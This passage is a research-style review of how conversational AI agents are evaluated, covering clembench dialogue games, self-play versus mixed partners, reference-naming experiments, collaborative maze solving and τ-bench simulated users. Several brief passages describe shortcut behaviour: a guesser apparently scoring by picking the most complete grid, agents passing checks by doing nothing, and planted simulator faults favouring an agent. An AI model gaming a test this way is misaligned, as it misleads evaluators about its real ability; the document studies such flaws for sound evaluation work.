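The clearest evidence that these are different abilities comes from *clembench2024* (Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2024), which had models play the reference game in nine languages. GPT-4 Turbo completed every episode in English but only 73% in Chinese. Its quality score on completed episodes was slightly higher in Chinese (88.6) than in English (87.2). In Telugu it completed 99% of episodes, but its quality score was 35.2, little better than the 33 expected from random guessing. The model therefore broke the format more often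 in Chinese than in Telugu but communicated far better, which is a dissociation in Schlangen's sense.

Evaluators need to read the transcripts even when a model scores high on both measures. Claude v1.3 completed all its reference games in 2023 and had the highest quality score of any model, 82.5, but its describer produced the same phrase, "Filled as cross", for 72.5% of the targets. GPT-4 scored lower, at 75, although its describer wrote 29 different expressions for the 40 targets. The designers made the two wrong grids by deleting cells from the right one, so Claude's guesser may have done well by choosing the most complete pattern and ignoring the description.

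### What a format error shows

Chalamalasetti and colleagues concede that the Game Master's checks are "rather strict" and reject even slight variations. They prefer this to a program that interprets what a player meant. Such a program would make its own mistakes, which would be harder to spot than a missing label. Beyer and colleagues also favor strict checks because a model that works as a component of other software has to produce output in an exact form.

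Strict rules can end a game even when the player's instructions are correct, as GPT-4's drawing games show. Half of the 40 grids were compact, with filled cells that form a pattern, and the other half were random. The Game Master aborted eight of the 20 compact episodes but only one of the random ones. In a sample output for a grid with two filled columns, GPT-4 correctly gives instructions to fill the first column and then the third. A person could easily draw the grid from this message, but it combines both instructions and includes the question "What is your next instruction?", which the Game Master is supposed to ask. Chalamalasetti and colleagues saw the same behaviour in the GPT-4 outputs they inspected.

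The prompt may have encouraged the error. Its worked examples alternate between the question and the instructions until the picture is complete, and GPT-4 produced the same kind of text. Compact grids need only a few instructions, so the whole exchange fits into one message. That could explain why most of the aborted episodes involved compact grids, but the researchers didn't test this explanation, for example by rewriting the prompt.

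However, writing the partner's lines can be a serious fault in a test of interaction, because an agent that invents what its partner will say has stopped responding to the partner. In the private/shared game, GPT-3.5 made up later turns of a mock job interview, and the rules did not penalise it. The checks did penalise this habit in a game where the partner's next question is always the same and the conversation mattered less.

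Taboo has a similar problem. A describer who forgets the label has made a formatting mistake, while one who says the forbidden word "snow" has failed at the game's central challenge, but both errors reduce the completion rate. Chalamalasetti and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 failed to complete all its Taboo episodes because it had difficulty with instructions of the form "don't say X". The Game Master records every violation, so a tester could report the two kinds separately. A tester could also run a more lenient program on the stored transcripts to count the episodes aborted over trivial errors, although this couldn't show how those episodes would have ended.

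Sometimes the test itself is wrong. A program that looks for the word "CLUE" will reject every reply if a translated prompt asks for a different word. Hakimov and colleagues faced this risk in all 30 of their languages, so they had one model translate the prompts and the matching rules together, used another company's model to compare the two, and asked native speakers to check six of the languages. In each language, at least one model completed 86% or more of its episodes. This rules out a general breakdown in any language, but a faulty rule in a single game could still go unnoticed.

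Another way to find out what completion measures is to train a model and see where it improves. Li (2026) did this in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* for the LM Playschool Challenge, a competition to improve models through dialogue games. Li trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, first on transcripts of successful play and then on pairs of good and bad moves in Wordle. On the public games, completion rose from 27% to 79% and quality from 39 to 50. On hidden instances of familiar games, completion rose from 47% to 83%.

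On games from unfamiliar families, completion fell from 35% to 33%, while quality rose from 11 to 24. If the model had learned to follow format instructions in general, completion should have risen on these games too, so it had apparently learned the formats of particular games. Most of the quality gain came from new variants of Wordle, the game Li had targeted. This result comes from one small model, and two other entries that started from the same model scored roughly twice as high as Li's overall on the unfamiliar games. Still, a high completion rate may show only that an agent is used to the games in the test, especially now that developers train models on them.

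### New instances and new versions

A fixed set of questions becomes less useful over time, but a game's designer can keep creating new instances as long as there is material for them. New instances are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. For Taboo, Chalamalasetti and colleagues sorted words from a large collection of web text into three bands by frequency and drew 20 targets from each. They removed vulgar words and took the forbidden words from a thesaurus. Wordle used a list of 2,309 possible targets, and a program could fill the random grids for the drawing game.

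The frequency bands give the designer some control over difficulty. GPT-3.5 completed 75% of its Taboo episodes whether the target words were common or rare. But its quality score fell from 87 for common words to 57 for rare ones, because the pair needed more guesses or never found the word.

In 2024, Beyer and colleagues created new instances of every game and compared the resulting ranking of 19 models with the earlier one. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.71, so about 85% of the pairs kept their order if there were no ties. The researchers conclude that the test measures ability at the games and not at particular instances. This is fair support, but weaker than it looks, because the models ranged from some that could hardly play to GPT-4, and such large differences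 would appear in both rankings even if the scores were quite noisy.

The scores were less stable than the ranking. Beyer and colleagues had also corrected some of the checks and scoring rules. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 60.9 in November 2023 to 51.1 in May 2024, while OpenChat 3.5, an open model, rose from 19.7 to 23.6. The models' names and version numbers had not changed, so a score means little without the version of the test. Differences within one version are safer to compare. The best open model trailed the best closed one by 55 points in June 2023, 41 in November and 23 the following May. Beyer and colleagues attribute part of that progress to models following the format better.

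By 2025, version 2.0 of the text benchmark had 14 games and 817 instances. A separate version with images had five games and 560 instances. In the text games, a "picture" is a grid of characters, so success shows little about whether an agent can relate words to what it sees. Some games exist in both forms with matching material, so a tester can check whether an agent that fails with images can handle the same situation in characters. The project's website, clembench's *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, links each game to parts of Schlangen's model, for instance Taboo to knowledge of language and of the world, and MatchIt to the situation and the partner.

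Automation keeps the tests affordable. A full run in 2023 took more than ten hours and cost about $50 in fees. For version 2.0, Schlangen and colleagues report about six hours on two graphics processors for a model with 70 billion parameters, and they estimate that a programmer can add a simple game in two to three hours. Exact repetition is harder to guarantee, because a company can change a closed model without notice and models usually choose their words partly at random. The 2023 tests were run with that randomness off, whereas Hakimov and colleagues left it on and ran the tests once in each language. Other researchers can still use the public archive of transcripts to recalculate old scores under new rules.

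### People and recent models

In 2023, Chalamalasetti and colleagues suspected that people would score near the maximum but had not tested it. Beyer and colleagues tested this a year later by playing the games themselves. Nobody played a game whose instances they had helped create. Each game had 10 to 15 episodes, and the players completed all of them. They scored 80.5 at Taboo and 95.2 at drawing, in addition to the 72 at Wordle and 100 at the reference game mentioned earlier. The average over the four games was 86.93.

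These results give the scale a more realistic upper end. Even people who knew the games well needed a second clue fairly often at Taboo, so an agent that scores 80 there does about as well as they did. But with only 12 episodes, one more failure at the reference game would have lowered the score for that game by eight points and the overall average by two.

Schlangen and colleagues compared the human average with that of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that led their table in 2025. The model averaged 82.23 on the same four games, 4.7 points below the people. Schlangen and colleagues describe the human result as average performance, but Beyer and colleagues had called it expert performance because all the players had come to know the games well during the project. The people played in 2024, while o3-mini's score comes from version 2.0, so the model and the people may not have had the same words and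 grids. The comparison also leaves out completion. It suggests that the gap between models and practised players had become small on these four games, but can't establish who was better.

The games still separate strong models in the tests that Hakimov and colleagues published in August 2026. In English, GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 over 14 games and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.4. The best open model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, scored 68.2, followed by GLM-5.2 with 65.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 64.8. Apertus-1.5-8B scored lowest of the nine models, with 21.4. GPT-5.4 also outscored Claude Opus 4.8 in all 30 languages, by margins ranging from 1.1 points in Romanian to 17.4 in Chinese. Its lead is therefore unlikely to be luck, although the languages are not 30 independent tests, since most of the material is translated from the same games.

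The differences among the three leading open models in English are much smaller, and their order changes from one language to another. GPT-5.4 can gain at most 8.2 more points in English, and stronger models were available by late 2026. If several of these newer models reach the high nineties, the overall score will hardly distinguish them. Larger grids and rarer target words would make the games harder again, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

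## Pairing the agent with a copy of itself, another model or a person

GPT-4's overall score of 59.5 in 2023 was a joint score for two copies of GPT-4. Self-play is easy to run and repeat, but the copies share the same training and habits, whereas in use an agent mostly deals with people or other models. One copy may understand a description that a person or a different model would not. A person who kept receiving Claude v1.3's stock description, "Filled as cross", would have had little information to work with.

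Agents that learn cooperative games by trial and error do much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves, as *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) notes in a study of the card game Hanabi. Language models seem to cope better. In that study, teams of o4-mini with one Grok 3 Mini player scored between o4-mini's self-play average of 11.3 and Grok 3 Mini's 14.9. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that game-playing programs written by different coding agents also work together. The best scores came from pairing GPT-6 Astra's programs with Claude Fable 5.1's, though some other mixed pairs scored below pairs of copies. But Hanabi players can give only hints of a fixed form, so these results are weak evidence about free conversation.

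### Four pairings of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

Chalamalasetti and colleagues also had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 play together, with each model taking each role. These mixed pairs played only the four games that need two model players: Taboo, Wordle with a critic, drawing and reference. The published self-play scores cover seven games, so a fair comparison requires recalculating them for these four. When GPT-4 plays with itself, the average completion rate is 93.1% and the average quality is 72.34. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 67.4.

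| | GPT-4 as second player | GPT-3.5 as second player |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as first player | 67.4 (recalculated from the table) | 55.6 |
| GPT-3.5 as first player | 42.4 | 43.0 (recalculated from the table) |

The first player describes the target in Taboo and the reference game, gives the instructions in the drawing game and makes the guesses in Wordle.

The recalculation shows that, on the same four games, GPT-3.5 scored practically the same with the stronger model as its partner as it did in self-play. Comparing against its published self-play score of 37.0 makes the stronger partner appear to raise the score by about five points, to 42.4.

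None of these scores shows how much each player contributed. Chalamalasetti and colleagues acknowledge that their measures "cannot make role-based distinctions". For example, if a describer writes usable descriptions 90% of the time and the guesser interprets 60% of those correctly, the pair succeeds in 54% of episodes, leaving aside lucky guesses. The score would be the same if the describer managed 60% and the guesser 90%.

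Swapping one player at a time helps, but the effect of each swap depends on which model is in the other role. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as first player adds about 13 points if the second player is GPT-3.5 and 25 if it is GPT-4. Making the same replacement in the second role adds about 12 points if the first player is GPT-4 and nothing if it is GPT-3.5.

The reference game shows how hard it is to explain such a pattern. GPT-4 succeeded in 30 of 40 episodes with its copy but only 19 when it described grids to GPT-3.5, which managed 22 with its own copy. (The difference between 19 and 22 could easily be chance.) GPT-4 and its copy may have shared habits of wording, or GPT-4's descriptions may have been good and GPT-3.5 too weak to use them. A tester could check by having GPT-4 describe grids to an unrelated model that is equally capable. If that model also did badly, shared habits would be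 the better explanation.

### How two people settle on a name

A single round can't show whether partners learn to understand each other. In 1986, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people match the same objects over several rounds. A *director* described each object, and a *matcher* had to find it. In their account, referring to something is joint work. One person proposes an expression, the other accepts it or asks for a better one, and together they make only as much effort as the task requires.

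In 1996, Susan Brennan and Clark called the result a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement between particular partners to see an object in a certain way. Once partners have a pact, they can refer to the object in a few words. The shorthand "the kneeler" in the earlier example would be one such pact. This shortening is a reliable finding, and *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) reports it again in 163 pairs of people who described abstract figures to each other.

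In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 1986 design with people and models in both roles. The objects were pictures of baskets, which have no obvious individual names. The director saw 12 of them in a particular order, and the matcher had to pick the same 12 out of 16 and arrange them in that order. Partners could type as many messages as they liked. They kept the same roles for four rounds, with a new order each time.

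The model was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off so it would reply quickly. Of the 89 pairs, 32 were two people and 18 were two copies of GPT-5.2. In 22 pairs a person directed the model, and in 17 the model directed a person.

A one-round experiment would have made the model look better than a person. In the first round, pairs of GPT-5.2 copies placed 92% of the baskets correctly, GPT-5.2 directing a person reached 85%, and pairs of people reached 80%. By the fourth round, the pairs of people had passed 90% with far fewer words. One pair, for example, settled on "scary rodent" for a basket they had first described at length. The copies had fallen to 77%. They started with about three times as many words as the people and never reduced the number. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy fell by about 15 points a round. Pairs with a human director and a model matcher started lowest, didn't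 improve and needed the most words and turns.

Some of this decline came from mistakes in ordering rather than a failure to agree on names. In later rounds, the model directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which loses points even if the matcher understands every word. A few self-play sessions with reasoning switched on ended at between 92% and 100%. These suggest that the fast setting also contributed to the decline, though there were at most two sessions per setting.

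### Two studies that disagree about copies

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for copies. In each turn, the director described a tangram, a figure made of simple geometric shapes, in one message. The matcher chose from ten figures, and both players then saw the right answer. Partners swapped roles after every turn, and each figure came up five times. The model was GPT-5 with a low level of reasoning.

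| Pair | Baskets: accuracy from first to last round | Tangrams: accuracy from first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% to over 90% | 81% to 93% |
| Two copies of the model | 92% to 77% | 56% to 99% |
| Person directs model | Lowest start of the four, no improvement | 54% to about 70% (roles alternated) |
| Model directs person | 85%, then about 15 points lower each round | As above |

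With the tangrams, the copies began hardly better than the mixed pairs of a person and a model, so they had to learn to understand each other from the feedback. But they learned far more from it than the mixed pairs did. The copies also described the tangrams differently from people, who used comparisons such as "the ice skater" in 68% of their descriptions. The copies relied on comparisons alone in only 5% and mostly listed shapes and angles.

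Jones and colleagues then wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them over time. They adjusted it in self-play until the copies' messages resembled human ones, and the copies became brief while remaining highly accurate. When GPT-5 was paired with people, the prompt made messages as short as those between two humans and improved accuracy slightly. These mixed pairs still did clearly worse than pairs of people, which testing in self-play alone would not have shown.

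Both studies found that a person and a model do worse together than two people, but their results differ on whether a model paired with a copy of itself improves with practice. Members of both teams looked for the reason in a joint paper, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, June 2026). They ran 40 self-play sessions with the baskets, using GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5. In half the sessions, the prompt asked the model to be concise but informative, much as in the basket study. In the other half, it explicitly told the model to shorten its descriptions over the rounds, as Jones and colleagues had done.

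The explicit prompt cut the words per round by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 was using fewer than three words per basket, reusing the same words and placing 97.5% of the baskets correctly. Under the vaguer prompt, both models stayed wordy. The researchers conclude that the conflicting results are due to the prompts, not the choice of baskets or tangrams.

That explains the difference in length better than the difference in accuracy. With their ordinary prompt, the copies in the tangram study barely became briefer either, going from 58 words to 56. But accuracy in the new experiment was high under both prompts, so the vaguer prompt can't be the whole reason it fell in the basket study. Unlike the basket study, the new experiment also showed the models the pictures and feedback from all earlier rounds, and it corrected some of the code. Either change might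 have prevented the decline, but nobody has tested them separately.

The two prompts differed in other ways, including output format. Because the agents played only with copies of themselves, the experiment doesn't show whether a stranger would understand labels such as "bunny red eye".

### Success without a pact

Copies may reuse the same words because any copy would have chosen them, even if they look as though they have formed a pact. To check for this, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with recordings of 42 pairs of people, all describing tangram pieces. GPT-5 identified the piece in 95.0% of rounds and people in 99.8%. But the people's descriptions shrank to about 30% of their original number of content words, while GPT-5's stayed at about 90%.

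The researchers then built artificial pairs from the transcripts by matching a round from one pair with a round from another in which the players described the same figure at a similar stage of the game. Both speakers knew the figure but had not played with each other. If shared wording comes from a pact, most of it should disappear in these artificial pairs.

Among people, the odds that a turn contained an expression the partners shared were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained a shared expression in both real and artificial pairs. A tester who saw only the real pairs might have taken that 98% as strong evidence of shared names.

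The result is less conclusive about whether GPT-5 formed any pacts. Its turns were about eight times as long as the human ones, so nearly every turn was bound to contain some shared expression, and the measure could hardly show a difference. A second measure, which counted how much wording the partners reused, showed a small difference. Still, the check needs only stored transcripts, so it takes less effort than bringing in a new partner after the last round.

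### Whether skill alone predicts skill with a partner

A pair can also fail because neither player can do the task. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, dealt with this by having 32 models solve six-by-six mazes both alone and with a copy. In the paired version, each player's map hid about half the cells, the two maps together showed the whole maze, and both players had to agree on every move. Another model extracted the route from the transcript.

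The main score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance still to go when the players stop making valid moves. A pair that gets within two steps of the goal in an eight-step maze scores 0.75. The researchers also gave each model both partial maps and had it try the maze alone. If a model succeeded alone but failed with a copy of itself, the need to combine two maps couldn't explain the failure.

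Half the models were nearly perfect alone with the full map, but almost all did reliably worse when paired with a copy of themselves. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini could both solve mazes alone, but in pairs of copies, o3 solved 66% and GPT-4.1-mini solved 1%. Their first messages may explain the difference. An o3 player began by laying out a coordinate system, sharing its map and asking for the missing cells, while GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but never clearly said where it was. Not every model had this gap. GPT-5 solved 97% with its copy, and the researchers traced the failures to errors in reading the transcripts.

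Success with a copy didn't reliably predict success with other models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 when paired with its copy, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.55 with its own. But Claude did better than GPT-4.1 when paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring 0.86 to 0.68 when Gemini opened the conversation and 0.68 to 0.63 when Gemini replied. Two Claude players sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the last move instead of proposing another. In other episodes they split up to explore separately, which the instructions didn't clearly forbid but the scoring program couldn't handle, so part of Claude's low score with its copy was due to the test's design.

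A pair's score also depended on which model spoke first. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened and 0.62 when it replied, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's less careful style. A tester who tries only one order could badly misjudge a pair. The odds of any disagreement were 40% lower when a model was paired with a copy of itself, so self-play offers fewer chances to see how an agent resolves disagreements.

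These models are now old, but Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, found a similar gap in a newer small model. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of mazes with the full map and almost none when two copies exchanged their complete responses. It did better when the copies exchanged only probabilities for the next move, which a separate program had first adjusted using results from other mazes. But the correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right helped GPT-5.4-nano about as much, so the adjustment may mostly have taught the pair about the mazes.

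*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) looked more closely at how pairs fail. Two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, worked on four puzzles in which each copy had different information or tools, with 100 conversations per puzzle. They succeeded in 60.5% of conversations overall. The success rate was lowest, at 34%, when one copy described a sequence of tangrams to the other, and highest, at 80%, when they looked for differences between two scenes.

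The clearest sign of trouble was failure to use feedback, as when a player resubmitted a sequence the program had already rejected. This occurred in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. GPT-4o itself identified the errors, so it may have missed some of its own weaknesses. New instructions aimed at the common failures raised the average success rate to 70.5%. The rate rose on all four puzzles, but no single puzzle's increase was large enough to rule out chance.

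PARLEY has no solo condition and no mixed pairs, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from working with a partner. A player that misreads the tangrams would fail however well it communicated, and an agent can also ignore feedback when working alone. Giving one agent both players' information and tools would help separate these problems from the difficulty of collaborating. For now, the maze results are better evidence that being able to do a task alone is not enough to do it with a partner.

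### Choosing a partner for the claim

The right partner depends on what the tester wants to say about the agent.

| Pairing | Claim it can support | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No partner, all the information | The agent has the skills that the task itself requires | Says nothing about communication |
| A copy | Two copies can do the task together, or do it better than the previous version's copies | Shared habits can raise or lower the score |
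| One fixed model, same role each time | One agent does better than another with this partner | The partner may suit one agent's style |
| Several other models, both roles and both speaking orders | The agent copes with unfamiliar models, and is weaker in a particular role | The models may share habits that people lack |
| People | The agent works well with people like the participants | Cost, and large differences between participants |

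Self-play is a sensible first step because it lets testers find broken prompts and scoring rules before paying for participants. But a low self-play score isn't a good reason to reject an agent, as Claude Sonnet 4's results showed. To claim that an agent has a problem specifically with collaboration, the tester also needs to run the solo condition, with the same information and the same chance to correct mistakes.

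Testing claims about people requires human participants, preferably in both roles and with pairs of humans doing the same task for comparison. Testing whether partners adapt to each other requires several rounds and a check with new or artificial partners. A language model playing a customer counts as another model, however human it sounds. In the tangram study, 59% of the people who played with the specially prompted GPT-5 took it for a person, but those pairs still did worse than pairs of humans.

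## Using a language model to play the user

A customer who contacts a shop has a practical goal, unlike someone playing Taboo. Hiring hundreds of people to play customers in every test is slow and expensive, so testers usually use a language model instead. This simulated user receives a goal and some personal details, then talks to the agent. Unlike the scripted travel agent in the private/shared game, it can answer questions the designer didn't anticipate. But its behaviour is part of the test, so an agent's score can change when a different model plays the customer.

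### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the best-known test of this kind, *τ-bench*, at Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. The agent works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders. The simulated user has an instruction that the agent can't see.

In one shop task, the user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to look up the prices, tell her she can save either $54.04 or $41.64, and file the return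 of the bottle.

When the simulated user ends the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches the expected final state and whether the agent's messages contained both amounts. The episode passes only if both checks succeed. As in Taboo, the players choose the wording and the order of the steps.

This only works if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues tested each instruction with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and rewrote the instruction until they found no ambiguity. The simulated customer therefore has unusually definite preferences, down to which payment card to use.

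Yao and colleagues warn that a pass may not be enough to show success. The policy requires the agent to ask Mei Davis to confirm the return before filing it, but the final database would look the same if the agent skipped that step. An agent that does nothing can also pass when the right outcome is no change. The simulated user makes mistakes too. In one episode, it approved the lamp the agent recommended without checking the lamp's features, although real customers also do this.

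### Later versions

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have tools of their own. If a customer's mobile data doesn't work, only the customer can look at the status bar or switch off airplane mode, so the agent has to guide them. A program tracks the state of the simulated phone, so the simulated user can report what the phone shows instead of making it up.

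This version also includes a solo condition in which the agent controls all the tools itself. Success rates were 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini when the agent had to work through a user. Barres and colleagues also gave some simulated users a persona, either an office worker who is comfortable with phones or a retired librarian who finds them overwhelming. Agents did better with the office worker. When the user had no persona, agents did about as badly as with the librarian or worse, so leaving out the persona doesn't produce an average customer.

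Two people checked each of 200 conversations for mistakes by GPT-4.1, which played the user. They found at least one in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the phone company ones. Most were harmless, but in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively, the mistake made the task impossible to complete. An airline agent could therefore fail about one episode in eight because of the simulated user's mistakes.

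Sierra released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026, adding a simulated bank with 698 internal documents and correcting errors in the older tasks. It also added phone calls in which the simulated customer may have an accent, speak from a noisy café and interrupt the agent. The calls restore some of the incremental processing that typed turns remove. According to *τ-Voice*, the paper on these calls, the agent's own behaviour caused 79–90% of the failures.

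### The same tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the user in the 165 original τ-bench tasks, with three people per task, for a total of 495 conversations. They also had 31 language models play the user in the same tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, passed 63.6% of the episodes with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

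The simulators also behaved differently from people. The table compares GPT-4o with the human participants.

| Share of the user's turns that | GPT-4o (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 1.0 | 29.0 |
| contain a polite expression | 49.0 | 15.3 |
| express uncertainty | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| suggest a different approach | 19.1 | 8.4 |

In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. Simulated users also rarely give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the τ-bench user is told to stop only once it has reached its goal.

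Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in "easy mode" by volunteering information and staying cooperative when it makes mistakes. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't vary these habits separately, so it can't show which one raises the success rate. Later evidence suggests that volunteering information isn't the main cause. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven simulators on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The simulators' most common fault was giving information before the agent had asked for it, against their instructions. On average, this lowered the agent's pass rate by about four points.

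It did change what the agent had to do. In successful episodes with such users, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. If a customer opens by giving her name and phone number, the agent can pass without showing that it would have asked for them. In 24.4% of the episodes that the agent passed, the simulated user broke its instructions. This figure is approximate because a language model graded the breaches, with only a limited check by one person.

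The human success rate also calls for some caution, because participants were playing a part and had nothing to gain from the refund. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort. This removed careless participants but may also have removed some of the confusion that real customers bring.

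### One number for how human a simulator is

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts cover behaviour: style, how the user gives information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. Each part averages several measures like those in the table. If *M* is the simulator's value on a measure and *H* is the human value, the score is 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*). GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, for politeness and about 7 for short turns.

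The fifth part measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and the sixth measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people. The index is the unweighted average of all six parts. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Zhou and colleagues also compared groups of human participants with one another in the same way, and those groups scored 92.7.

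A simulator with a high index doesn't necessarily predict success rates well, because it can score well on some parts of the index and badly on others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched human success rates as closely as one group of people matched another, but its index was only 60.3 because it didn't talk like them. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but was considerably worse at predicting success. Someone who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed should look at the success-rate part of the index.

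The behavioural parts also compare averages, so a simulator that is polite in half of every customer's turns would get the same politeness score as one that plays half its customers as always polite and the rest as curt. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) therefore compares the full distribution of behaviour.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, tested such measures by planting ten faults in a simulator. One fault made the simulated user approve broken work, and another made it favour a particular agent. A version of the User-Sim Index's behavioural measure didn't reliably drop for any of the ten. Three other sets of measures caught five or six, and the team's own set caught all ten. However, the team designed its set with these kinds of fault in mind,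 and a set of many measures has more chances to catch a fault than a single index. The tasks were also different, with users and agents working on things like web apps and games. Still, a tester who relied on the index alone could easily have missed a badly biased simulated user.

### When the user disagrees with the database

After each conversation, participants in the τ-bench study said whether the agent had completed their task. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the episodes that failed the automatic check and in at most 67% of those that passed, since they judged 33% of the passed episodes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Knowing the automatic result would therefore hardly help predict a participant's judgment.

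Some of these disagreements are probably mistakes by the user. A customer who is told that the return is on its way can't see that the agent has refunded the wrong card. In other cases the check may be at fault, because it accepts only one outcome and later audits found errors in the original tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues don't report how many cases were of each kind. Someone would have to read the failed conversations to find out.

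Refusals are different because a participant can be right that the task wasn't completed even when the agent acted correctly and passed the automatic check. The survey let participants answer that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy, which it had clearly explained. Of the episodes given this answer, 81% passed the automatic check. The 33% may include some of these cases.

Suppose a traveller wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. An agent that makes the change anyway will please the traveller but fail the check. It should fail, because following the policy was part of its job and a customer can't waive it. But an agent that curtly refuses may pass just as easily as one that explains the rule and points out that the traveller can cancel and book again. This difference matters a great deal in a test of situated language understanding,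 because a traveller who leaves without knowing why the agent refused, or what else they could do, has not been understood very well.

The best solution is to use the database to check whether the agent acted correctly, and to ask the user whether the agent was clear. The report can then list completed tasks, correct refusals that the user understood, correct refusals that the user didn't understand, and failures. If many users understand a refusal and are still unhappy, the company's policy may be bad, but the agent shouldn't lose points for it.

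A simulated user's ratings are a poor substitute for people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for how human-like it seemed and by 18% for the overall rating. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Scores depend on who plays the user

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the simulator. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. In Jain and Sandhu's later tests with seven simulators, GPT-5.5's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and its score on the shop tasks alone ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. Differences of this size could easily reverse the ranking of two agents tested with different simulators.

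Success rates also vary between groups of real users. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom played four of 18 shop tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 50.6% of episodes with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

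All the Standard American English speakers in the study were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, and participants reported their own dialect. So the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. But it shows that a single simulated success rate can hide large differences between users.

The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users. In the failures with people, they blamed the agent alone for only 24.5% and the person for 62.2%. Some of these people may have misread or forgotten part of a complicated instruction. Real customers already know what they want, so role-play may make people look like worse users than they are. But real customers can also be unclear, and an agent that understands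 its partner should be able to resolve some of that confusion.

### Measuring calibration

A simulator can get the average right and still be wrong about most kinds of task. To detect this, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a measure called expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the tasks into bins by difficulty and compared the agent's success with people and with simulated users in each bin:

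ECE = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

For bin *i*, *hᵢ* is the success rate with people, *sᵢ* is the success rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is the bin's share of the human episodes. A perfectly calibrated simulator would score 0.

Suppose 60% of the human episodes are easy tasks and 40% are hard ones. On the easy tasks, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with simulated users and 75% with people. On the hard tasks, it succeeds 20% of the time with simulated users and 40% with people. The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17 points. Comparing only the overall averages, 62% with simulated users and 61% with people, would hide almost all of this error.

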